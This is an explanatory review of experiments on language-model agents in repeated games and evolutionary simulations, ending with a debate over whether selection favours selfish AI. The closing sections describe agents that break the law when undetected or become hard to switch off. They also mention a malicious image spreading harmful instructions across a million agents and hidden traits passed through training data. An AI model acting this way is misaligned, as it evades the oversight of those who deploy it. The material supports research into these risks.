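### Correct answers and unchanged play

Language models may ignore payoffs because they can't work them out. To check this, Huynh and colleagues interrupted some games to ask one player whether it would earn more on average by contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or by contributing nothing and missing it. They asked in separate calls, so the answers could not affect play.

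Claude Haiku answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. In the first and fifth rounds at 10 per cent risk, 97 per cent of these three models' answers were that contributing nothing would give a higher payoff. Yet the same players contributed 20.1 units on average, compared with 20.3 at 90 per cent risk, where they mostly gave the opposite answer. However, the question set out the two plans side by side and the request for a move did not, so the models may never have compared the plans while playing.

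GPT-4 had a similar gap between prediction and play in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Akata, Schulz and colleagues. In one of their games, two players score only if they choose the same option. The player who prefers that option gets 10 points and the other gets 7. GPT-4's partner alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it scored only every second round and averaged 5 points per round. It could have averaged 8.5 by matching its partner.

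When the researchers asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from the fifth round on, but it still didn't act on its predictions. It started to alternate only when they had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In games with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated more often when it predicted first than when it didn't, and its human partners scored higher.

GPT-4 responded to the payoffs in the table. When the researchers changed them so that the other option was worth more to it, GPT-4 switched to that option and chose it every time. But it failed to take into account which payoffs it could get given its partner's move.

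### Reactions to other players

Language models often react more to other players than to the stakes. Huynh and colleagues placed each model in a group with five scripted partners. For every model except Grok, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in contributions, while the risk level, alone and in combination with partner type, explained at most 5 per cent. For a player that always maximised its payoff, risk would have explained half of the variation.

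The language models chose the most profitable response in only 186 of 1,000 scripted games, and in all 186 that response was to contribute a fair share. When their partners never contributed, the target was out of reach and every unit an agent contributed was wasted. An agent could reasonably spend a few rounds finding this out, and Claude Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna did roughly that. But Qwen and Grok each contributed about 30 of their 40 units, including more than 11 after the target had become impossible to reach.

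Akata and colleagues found that in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once. This persisted when they changed the labels, the order of the options or the cover story, but GPT-4 became more forgiving when they mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes. Both players knew when the game would end, and constant defection is an equilibrium in such a game, so unforgiving play was not necessarily an error. However, GPT-4 probably had not calculated this, because it did not change its behaviour in the final round or when the chance of another round varied.

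Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models, and limited them to one-word answers. Later models adapt better. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports that language models respond within a few rounds when an opponent switches strategy.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, including several of the strongest then available, in 38 games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after a defection, which is close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected in both cases. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting.

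The last round of a fixed-length game is a simple way to test whether payoffs drive such reciprocity, because defection can no longer be punished. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth, as expected if it was responding to payoffs. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth. Affonso ran each condition only once for these larger models, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

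### Human averages without human behaviour

A population of language models can produce a similar overall pattern to a human population even if its members follow different rules. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues repeated the largest human experiment on network reciprocity, with language models in place of its 1,229 participants. They used the same two networks, a grid and a network in which the number of neighbours varied, and control conditions that reshuffled neighbours every round. They called the two actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma.

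Nine open models behaved very differently from each other on the grid. The researchers continued with the version of Llama 4 whose average was closest to the human average. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it had with people, and reached similar levels on both fixed networks. The table compares how often individuals cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.

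| Condition | Human average | Llama 4 average | Human spread | Llama 4 spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven network, fixed neighbours | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled neighbours | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven network, reshuffled neighbours | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

In three of the four conditions, the language models varied much less from one another than the people did. They also followed different rules from people. On the fixed grid, when the same share of their neighbours cooperated, models that had cooperated differed from people by an average of 39 percentage points in their probability of cooperating again. After defecting, the models responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players reduced the difference between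 models and people but did not eliminate it.

The match in averages is weak evidence that the language model resembles people, because the researchers chose the model for that match. The mismatch in individual behaviour is more informative, since it remained despite that choice. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025), calibrated language models reproduced average human behaviour in a range of games. But because individual behaviour can differ even when averages match, an evolutionary model fitted to such averages could still predict the wrong response to a change in payoffs or neighbours.

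### Modelling a habit as a fixed type

Stable habits arguably make language models easier to model than agents that learn. Individual hawks and doves in the hawk-dove game don't respond to payoffs either. A language model that contributes 2 per round whatever the risk is close to an ideal type for the between-agent reading, because a researcher can measure its payoffs against other types without predicting how it will learn.

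Huynh and colleagues measured payoffs in groups that mixed two of their five language models in every proportion, then calculated what would happen if agents copied each other by the Fermi rule and new types appeared only rarely, as in α-Rank. They compared a population of six, in which everyone plays in the same group, with a population of 30, in which agents form random groups of six.

In the population of six, selection favoured Qwen at every risk level. The population spent 89 per cent of its time with Qwen at 10 per cent risk, 66 per cent at 50 per cent risk and 47 per cent at 90 per cent risk. In the population of 30, selection still favoured Qwen at 10 per cent risk, but Gemini took over almost completely at 50 and 90 per cent.

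The difference comes from whom the agents compare themselves with, as in the four-player public goods game. If one Qwen agent joins five Gemini agents at 90 per cent risk, it usually skips the last payment and the group often misses the target. The Gemini agents' average payoff falls from 20 to 9.2, while Qwen earns 9.5. In a population of six, imitation therefore favours Qwen, even though its missed payments lowered the other agents' payoffs.

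In a population of 30 with a single Qwen agent, each Gemini agent shares a group with it only 5/29 of the time. The Gemini agents earn about 18.1 on average, while Qwen still earns 9.5, so Qwen tends to disappear. The switch happens at a population of only seven agents for 90 per cent risk and eight for 50 per cent. It also affects how often groups reach the target. At 90 per cent risk, the models selected in the population of six would reach it 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a model picked at random and 100 per cent for Gemini.

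These winners stayed the same under stronger selection and in larger populations. But under weak selection in the population of six, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly led at 50 and 90 per cent risk, and removing one of the five candidates could also change a winner. The payoffs also all came from one prompt. With that prompt, Qwen skipped its last payment 97 per cent of the time at low and high risk, but only 57 per cent under one rewording. This skipped payment caused most of the failures in groups with Qwen, so a different wording could plausibly change which model wins.

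A product name is an even less reliable label for a type. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 to 57 per cent in Gemini 3. An operator who updates an agent may therefore replace a cooperator with a defector, or the reverse, without any selection by payoff.

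The fixed-type approach is still reasonable for a particular model version and prompt, if the modeller measures how the agent reacts to different partners. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed 20 units among its own copies but 14.6 beside five Grok agents, because it stopped once the Grok agents had filled the pool. Labelling it simply as a fair-share player would leave out this difference. Its strategy is a rule for responding to others, like tit-for-tat, and a new prompt can change that rule as much as a new model can.

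## What happens when researchers apply evolutionary selection to language-model agents?

A habit that doesn't depend on payoffs can still spread if people or programs copy the agents that have it. Huynh and colleagues simulated this copying for five language models in their disaster game, and other researchers have done so for other games. Most of these studies resemble empirical game-theoretic analysis of trained agents. The researchers measure what language models, or strategies the models wrote, earn against each other, then apply a selection rule such as the Moran process, the Fermi rule or the replicator equation.

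In these studies, researchers measure the agents' payoffs but program the copying themselves. The results can show which behaviours would win if agents spread by payoff in the assumed way, but not whether agents do spread this way.

The strategy that wins under selection also doesn't predict how a given model will behave. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares a simulated population under selection with language models as the stakes of a repeated prisoner's dilemma rise. Multiplying all payoffs by ten only speeds up the replicator equation, but under the Fermi rule it has the same effect as making β ten times larger. Higher stakes therefore helped constant defectors invade the simulated population. Five language models, however, played like constant defectors less often as the stakes rose. The two results don't conflict, because the models were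 fixed and not under selection.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. For each of three prompt styles, each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies in words, and GPT-4o turned them into code. One prompt described the game. Another also had the model criticise and rewrite its strategy. The third told a story, such as a trade negotiation, and avoided game-theory terms. Selection can act only on strategies the models produce, and Claude often refused to write an aggressive one for a story about academic researchers, so the team changed the story to one about commercial engineering.

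Each simulated population had 12 agents. Each agent had an attitude instead of a single strategy, and for every match it drew one of the 25 strategies written for that attitude. Every pair played 1,000 rounds before each step of a Moran process, which continued until all 12 agents had the same attitude. In some runs, noise reversed each action with 10 per cent probability.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), added four models from Chinese companies. The table shows how often the population became entirely aggressive, averaged over the three prompt styles. Balanced populations started with four agents of each attitude, and the others started with eight aggressive agents, two cooperative and two neutral.

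| Model | Balanced start | Balanced start, noise | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Aggressive share at the start* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 22% | 50% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 23% | 42% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 27% | 34% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 32% | 48% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 33% | 53% | 66% |
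| GPT-5.4 Mini | 6% | 23% | 32% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13% | 40% | 43% | 74% |
| Qwen3-Max | 9% | 35% | 33% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11% | 28% | 37% | 59% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17% | 37% | 57% | 73% |

An attitude with no advantage or disadvantage takes over in a share of runs equal to its share of the starting population. If two thirds of the agents start out aggressive and aggression takes over in 60 per cent of runs, it is therefore at a slight disadvantage, because a neutral attitude would take over in about 67 per cent.

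Without noise, aggression did worse than its starting share would predict in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt that began with an aggressive majority, and in all 30 that began balanced. Among the four newer Western models, the cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve balanced cases and the neutral attitude in the other two. The difference between cooperative and neutral means little, because both kinds of strategy usually start by cooperating and then reciprocate. They therefore earn almost the same, and once aggression has gone, chance largely determines which of them takes over.

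The starting mix matters because some of these payoffs form a stag hunt. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 per round against each other and about 2.18 against the rest. The other strategies earned 1.55 against aggressive ones and about 3 among themselves. Suppose 8 of the 12 agents are aggressive:

- An aggressive agent meets 7 aggressive agents and 4 others, and earns 7 × 1.81 + 4 × 2.18 = 21.4.
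- Any other agent meets 8 aggressive agents and 3 of its own kind, and earns 8 × 1.55 + 3 × 3 = 21.4.

The population therefore starts at its tipping point. Aggressive agents won 66 per cent of these runs, almost the same as their starting share. From a balanced start, the other agents earned 19 per cent more than the aggressive ones, which won only 14 per cent of runs. The Moran process behaved as the theory in the first section predicts, but applying that theory required measuring the payoffs first.

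### What noise does

In all 30 combinations, noise made aggression win more often from a balanced start. This is probably the most consistent result in this line of work. Earlier evolutionary models explain why, since mistakes trap tit-for-tat players in retaliation.

With the plain prompt, two cooperative strategies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet each earned 2.99 per round without noise and 2.07 with it. In a balanced population, its cooperative and neutral agents earned about 65 per cent more than its aggressive ones without noise, but only about 25 per cent more with it. Willis, Du and colleagues suggest that noise also hides aggression, because an opponent can't tell whether a defection was deliberate. Zúñiga Bolívar had the Chinese models write separate strategies for noisy games, so ignorance of the noise doesn't explain their result.

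When aggressive agents started in the majority, noise removed most of cooperation's advantage. Aggression's win rate exceeded its starting share in 9 of the 30 combinations, most of which involved Chinese models.

### "Aggressive" agents that cooperate

When aggressive strategies take over a population, the agents' payoffs can differ greatly. Models' aggressive strategies usually became more successful after the models criticised and rewrote them, largely because the new versions cooperated more. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 2.57 against cooperative opponents after rewriting, up from 2.09.

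The change was larger for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When two of its aggressive strategies played each other, each earned 1.00 per round with the plain prompt, the payoff for constant mutual defection, and 2.43 after rewriting. Aggression also became much harder to displace. When aggressive strategies started in the majority, they won 12 per cent of runs with the plain prompt and 59 per cent after rewriting.

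Willis, Du and colleagues warn that rewriting could make aggressive outcomes more likely in deployed systems, as does Zúñiga Bolívar. The warning holds if outcomes are judged by whether the winning strategies are labelled aggressive. But a population made up entirely of Claude's rewritten aggressive strategies would earn about four fifths of the payoff from full cooperation. Counting which attitude won therefore overstates the harm, and average payoff is a better measure.

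### Five hundred users in anonymous groups

Average payoffs were very low in some of the simulations by Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant based on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini. Each user asked for either a "collective" or a "selfish" strategy, or used a synonym such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic". The models wrote the strategies in advance, and the assistants played three games in groups of either 4 or 64:

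- **Public goods.** A player contributes 1 unit or keeps it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the group.
- **Collective risk.** Everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. A player who doesn't contribute earns 1 extra either way.
- **Common resource.** Players harvest a stock that grows back, and a player who harvests intensively takes twice as much as one who shows restraint.

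Each game lasted 20 rounds. Players saw how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. After four games, each user compared payoffs with a random other user and copied that user's model and attitude according to the Fermi rule. Models and attitudes also occasionally changed at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0 per cent if the group's total payoff is the lowest possible and 100 per cent if it is the highest.

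| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Larger groups also had much lower welfare in all three games when the researchers made selection four times weaker or four times stronger.

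The theory of reciprocity predicts both these results and the seemingly opposite ones for populations of 12. A reciprocator's retaliation in a two-player game affects only the player who defected, whereas a player in an anonymous group can retaliate only by withholding cooperation from everyone, including those who cooperated.

One player's behaviour also has less influence on the others in a large group. A typical collective strategy from GPT-5.4 Mini contributes to the public good if at least half the group contributed in the previous round. In a group of 4, one player's decision changes the contribution rate by 25 percentage points, which can easily push it below half. In a group of 64, it changes the rate by less than 2 points, so a free-rider is unlikely to affect what anyone else does.

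The payoffs of the public goods game also change with group size. A contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Free-riding is therefore more tempting in the larger group, even apart from any effect of group size on reciprocity, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

Reciprocity within the 20 rounds seems a more likely explanation for the better outcomes in small groups than *group selection*, which Willis, Zhao and colleagues propose. In their account, some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If such luck were the main cause, averaging each user's payoff over more games should weaken the effect. But the share of collective users hardly changed in any of the three games when the researchers raised the number of games per generation from 4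 to 16.

In the collective risk game, collective users failed to prosper partly because they contributed too much. The best outcome occurs when exactly half the group contributes. When most users were collective, a selfish user could keep its unit without endangering the target.

The labels "collective" and "selfish" also predict welfare poorly here. When selection was four times stronger, the share of collective users in the common resource game fell from 56 to 12 per cent in groups of four, but welfare rose from 91 to 94 per cent. Welfare rose because Gemini's selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups, had taken over.

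Group size is distinct from the size of the population that users copy from. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six players and found that the larger population favoured the more reliable contributor. Willis, Zhao and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive", meaning that it identifies where imitation leads but not how quickly real users would get there.

### Strategies passed on through prompts

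In the simulations so far, an agent that copies another's attitude chooses from a fixed set of strategies. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, instead let each generation write new strategies after reading the old ones. Twelve agents played a donor game for 12 rounds. Each started with 10 units, and in every round one member of each pair decided how much to give the other, who received double that amount. No two agents met twice, so direct reciprocity was impossible. But donors could see how recipients had treated others, which allowed cooperation based on reputation.

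After each game, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o, whose agents became increasingly distrustful. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only Claude's populations used this to earn more. Populations of the same model developed differently across runs, so a single run would be weak evidence about a model.

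Agents read in their prompt that the best-performing half would survive. Each unit an agent gave away left it 1 unit poorer and a rival 2 units richer, so an agent trying to improve its rank had an additional reason to give less. However, each agent's stated goal was to maximise its own units, and the effect of the survival remark is unclear.

A bigger difficulty is that the model rewrites strategies instead of copying them, so its writing habits could change the population without any selection. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before a task) and asked them arithmetic questions. When wrong answers cost money and rewritten versions of profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt agents, accuracy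 rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds.

In a control condition, the researchers removed all payments and chose at random which agents to replace and which prompts to rewrite. Accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This increase was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the increase under selection. Without this control, researchers could easily mistake the effects of rewriting for the effects of selection. Vallinder and Hughes did not run such a control and, according to Pilgrim and colleagues, acknowledge the problem. Their ranking of the three models in the donor game may therefore partly reflect how each model rewrites strategies.

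### Tournaments with short matches

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had language models choose each move themselves in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, an OpenAI model and a Google model. The agents played over five phases. After each phase, the researchers multiplied the number of agents of each type by the square of that type's relative score and rounded the result.

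The researchers also varied the chance that a match would end after each round. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 4 more than the mutual-defection payoff in the first round and only that payoff afterwards. A player who cooperates earns 2 more than that payoff in every round. Cooperation is therefore the better choice only if the chance of another round is above one half. The theory predicts that cooperation can last when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent.

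The tournaments fit this prediction. In the tournament where each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves and grew from 2 agents to 16. The other 8 agents at the end used a strategy that begins by defecting and then plays tit-for-tat. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent of its moves and was extinct by the third phase. In the corresponding tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 agents to 3 and Gemini stayed at 2.

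When matches had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, every model and strategy kept the same number of agents through all five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as a balance between cooperative and exploitative strategies, but rounding may also be responsible. A type with two agents needs a score about 12 per cent above average to gain a third, and can fall about 13 per cent below average before losing one. Under a replicator equation, smaller differences would have gradually changed the population. The researchers also ran each main condition only once, so the finer differences between tournaments could be due to chance.

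### Programs that can read each other

Reciprocity requires some information about the other player. In an *open-source game*, players provide it by submitting programs that can read each other's code before choosing their moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave each Kimi-K2 agent one of three goals: to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting the other player, or to use deception where it helped. The agents saw each other's programs and results, and rewrote their own programs over ten rounds. The researchers averaged the payoffs for each pairing and applied the replicator equation to the three types of agent.

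In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. The same model with the same three goals produced a different result in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. There, the plain payoff maximisers won from every starting mix. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to write as a program, whereas cooperating on a grid requires planning in space and time.

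The replicator equation's two stable outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma should also be interpreted cautiously. Each pairing's payoffs are averages over ten runs, and the agents kept revising their programs during those runs. The resulting payoff table is fixed, so it would become wrong if the agents continued to adapt.

### Which company's model cooperates?

The models rank differently across studies. GPT-4o was the least cooperative model in the donor game, but OpenAI's models cooperated more than Google's in every tournament run by Payne and Alloui-Cros. Among the models in the first table, GPT-5.4 Mini's populations resisted aggression best without noise, but GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with noise. The studies used different games and model versions, and some asked models for individual moves while others asked for whole strategies.

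Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than anything else tested, but acknowledges that company is confounded with other factors. Each company's model wrote the code for its own strategies, so a difference in coding could look like a difference in attitude. Results also differed between Google's two models. With the plain prompt and a balanced start, aggression won 2 per cent of runs for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

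The choice of prompt can affect the result more than the choice of model. When the population starts with an aggressive majority and there is no noise, the models' averages in the first table range from 32 to 57 per cent, a spread of 25 points. Changing the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone moved the result by 47 points.

The study of Chinese models removed the coding problem by having GPT-5.4 Mini write all the code, but differences between companies remained. With the plain prompt and a balanced start, aggression won 1 per cent of runs for Qwen3-Max and 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When Zúñiga Bolívar had another model rewrite the code for about a tenth of the strategies, these figures changed by at most 4 percentage points. But the cooperative attitude became the most frequent winner in 9 of 12 cases, up from 6. That count depends on near-ties between cooperative and neutral strategies,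 so it is too unstable to use for ranking companies. A model's country of origin did not predict aggression's success either, since aggression won an average of 5 per cent of runs for both the four Chinese models and the four newer Western ones.

A model's ranking can also change with the size of the group. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest rate of aggressive takeover in two-player games without noise. But in groups of 64, its selfish strategies spread to 65 per cent of users in the public goods game and 80 per cent in the collective risk game, far more than any other model's.

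## Does anything like this selection act on deployed AI systems?

In these experiments, researchers wrote the rule by which successful agents spread. Nobody has written such a rule for deployed AI systems, so any selection among them has to come from the choices of developers, firms and users. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others.

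Deployed AI systems almost certainly meet all three conditions for some traits, since people copy useful models and abandon useless ones. The replicator equation more specifically requires that agents spread because of their payoffs from interacting with other agents.

### Many agents, few models

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that a small number of similar models will power many AI agents, because the most capable models are so expensive to train. A million agents might therefore run on only a handful of models, and all the copies of a model would share its faults. Copies can still differ in their prompts. Hendrycks expects some firms to tell their agents not to break the law and others to tell them not to get caught.

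With so few models, a single update can matter more than any amount of selection. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the general mathematical description of evolution, separates the two effects. Let z be how often a type of agent cooperates, w the factor by which its numbers grow, and w̄ the average of w over all agents. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

The first term is selection, which depends on whether cooperative types grow faster. The second is change within each type. The replicator equation has only the first term because its types never change.

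Suppose model A runs 70 per cent of agents and cooperates 90 per cent of the time, while model B runs the other 30 per cent and cooperates half the time. Over a year, the number of agents running A grows by 10 per cent and the number running B by 40 per cent, because B is cheaper. Selection then lowers average cooperation by 2.1 percentage points. If A's developer also releases an update that cuts A's cooperation to 60 per cent, the update lowers the average by another 19.4 points, which is the second term. Payoffs in the game caused neither change. An update this large is plausible, since Affonso found a larger drop between two of OpenAI's small models.

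### What one model passes to the next

Inheritance is easy to find. Anyone with a model's parameters or prompt can copy them exactly. Developers also fine-tune new models from existing ones, or train them on another model's output (distillation). Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch inherits something, because developers reuse successful architectures, datasets and training environments.

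Descent among AI systems is messier than in the standard equations, where each new agent inherits its strategy from a single parent. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, note that AI developers borrow ideas from many sources and sometimes replace a whole design. Both practices make lineages harder to trace, and selection is somewhat weaker when lineages mix.

Text is also an unreliable way to pass on information. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A strategy that agents reword each time they pass it on could decay in the same way.

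Training data can carry traits that no reader would notice. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. If this were common, agents could inherit dispositions through data that looked harmless.

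Subliminal learning seems to be fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. The effect was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. One version of Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of answers before training. After training, the figure was 50.4 per cent when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only 12.9 per cent when the test used none. A trait inherited this way might therefore never appear in agents whose operators write their own prompts. However, the original study found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, which Nief and colleagues could not examine because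 OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

### Why people switch

The third condition is the doubtful one. Firms and users can choose a model for its price, speed, brand or general quality, or because it came with software they already had. Hendrycks's example of evolution outside biology is the web browser. Microsoft kept people on Internet Explorer partly by preventing them from removing it, and users left when it displayed too many websites badly. Neither reason resembles a payoff from one browser interacting with another.

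A behaviour can also spread without benefiting anyone who adopts it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 study by Gu and colleagues in which one malicious image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps this took grew only logarithmically with the network's size. This kind of spread is closer to an epidemic than to agents imitating successful peers.

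In their simulation of 512 users, Willis and colleagues assume that people tell each other roughly how satisfied they are with their assistants. That is plausible where results are easy to measure. A shop can try two pricing programs and keep the more profitable one. But someone whose assistant has negotiated a refund doesn't know what another assistant would have got. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names gradient descent as the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems, and lists replacement based on performance after deployment among the pressures that could become more relevant.

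Nobody seems to have published records that link what agents earn from other agents to how many people later adopt them. Selection by payoff among deployed agents is therefore still an assumption.

### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition will subject deployed AI systems to this kind of selection. He calls an AI selfish if its behavior helps it spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

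He argues that an agent willing to break the law when it can get away with it has every option a law-abiding agent has, and more. Firms under pressure will tend to keep whichever agent gets better results, and to drop checks that slow it down. Agents can also survive for reasons unrelated to their results. An agent deeply embedded in a firm's operations is more likely to stay in use, and to become the basis for later versions, than one that is easy to switch off. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, because less careful ones will take their customers. Generations of AI could also be so short that small advantages would add up quickly.

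Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks that their own developers don't fully understand. This change shows that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence for the main claim, because it doesn't show that selfish systems won more users than unselfish ones.

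### The breeders' reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs docile by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Selection produces selfish animals when nobody chooses which ones breed, but people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using the broad definition of selection to show that it applies to AI, then drawing conclusions that hold only for selection that nobody directs.

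They add that competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and regulators punish failures. They accept that bred systems could be harmful, since an army could breed AI for lethality. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems which copied themselves and competed without human control would be very dangerous.

The reply is strong against the idea that AI systems will evolve to turn on their own users, but much weaker for social dilemmas. Airline passengers choose safe airlines because they would be the ones to die in a crash. When an agent defects in a social dilemma, its own user gains and someone else's agent loses, so users who choose entirely in their own interests could still select for agents that obey them but don't cooperate with other agents.

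*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without such control. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that even breeding can go wrong, because people can test only how a complex system behaves, and tests can miss rare disasters. An agent that causes a disaster once in 10,000 tasks, on average, has about a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests, but would cause about 100 disasters in its first million tasks.

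Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* points out that breeders produced tame dogs for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But the example doesn't address rare failures, which matter more when millions of agents share them.

Müller and colleagues also object that anyone can copy and modify an open model, and that online platforms may favour agents that hold people's attention. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that selection by many people with different preferences is still breeding, and that an addictive AI would be like a cigarette, harmful because a company designed it for profit. This part of the dispute is mostly about terminology, since both sides expect attention-seeking agents to spread if platforms reward them.

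### What would settle it?

Sycophancy, the trait people most often mention, can't settle the matter because both sides predict it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich and argues that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and sycophantic. Hendrycks also predicts sycophancy, because an agent can spread by merely appearing useful.

A better test would compare agents that cost the same and do their jobs equally well. If Hendrycks is right, agents that have weaker constraints or are harder to remove should gain users, and these traits should become more common from one version to the next even though developers train against them. If Boudry is right, these traits should become rarer once people discover them. He says this is already happening, because AI companies retrain models that appear deceptive.

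Such a test needs records that few developers publish. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of their prompts, memories, tools, fine-tuned add-ons and merged models. Researchers would also need to know how many copies of each version people used, and why. Otherwise a trait could appear to help an agent spread when people had chosen the agent because its model was the cheapest. Offering randomly chosen users versions that differ in only one trait would avoid this problem.

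Rana and Singh also list five properties to check in any system of agents:

- It can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Changes to prompts, memories, tools or code persist.
- Something generates variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning.
- Something selects among the variants, such as benchmarks, engagement or sales.
- The agents have access to an outside environment, such as a browser or cloud servers.

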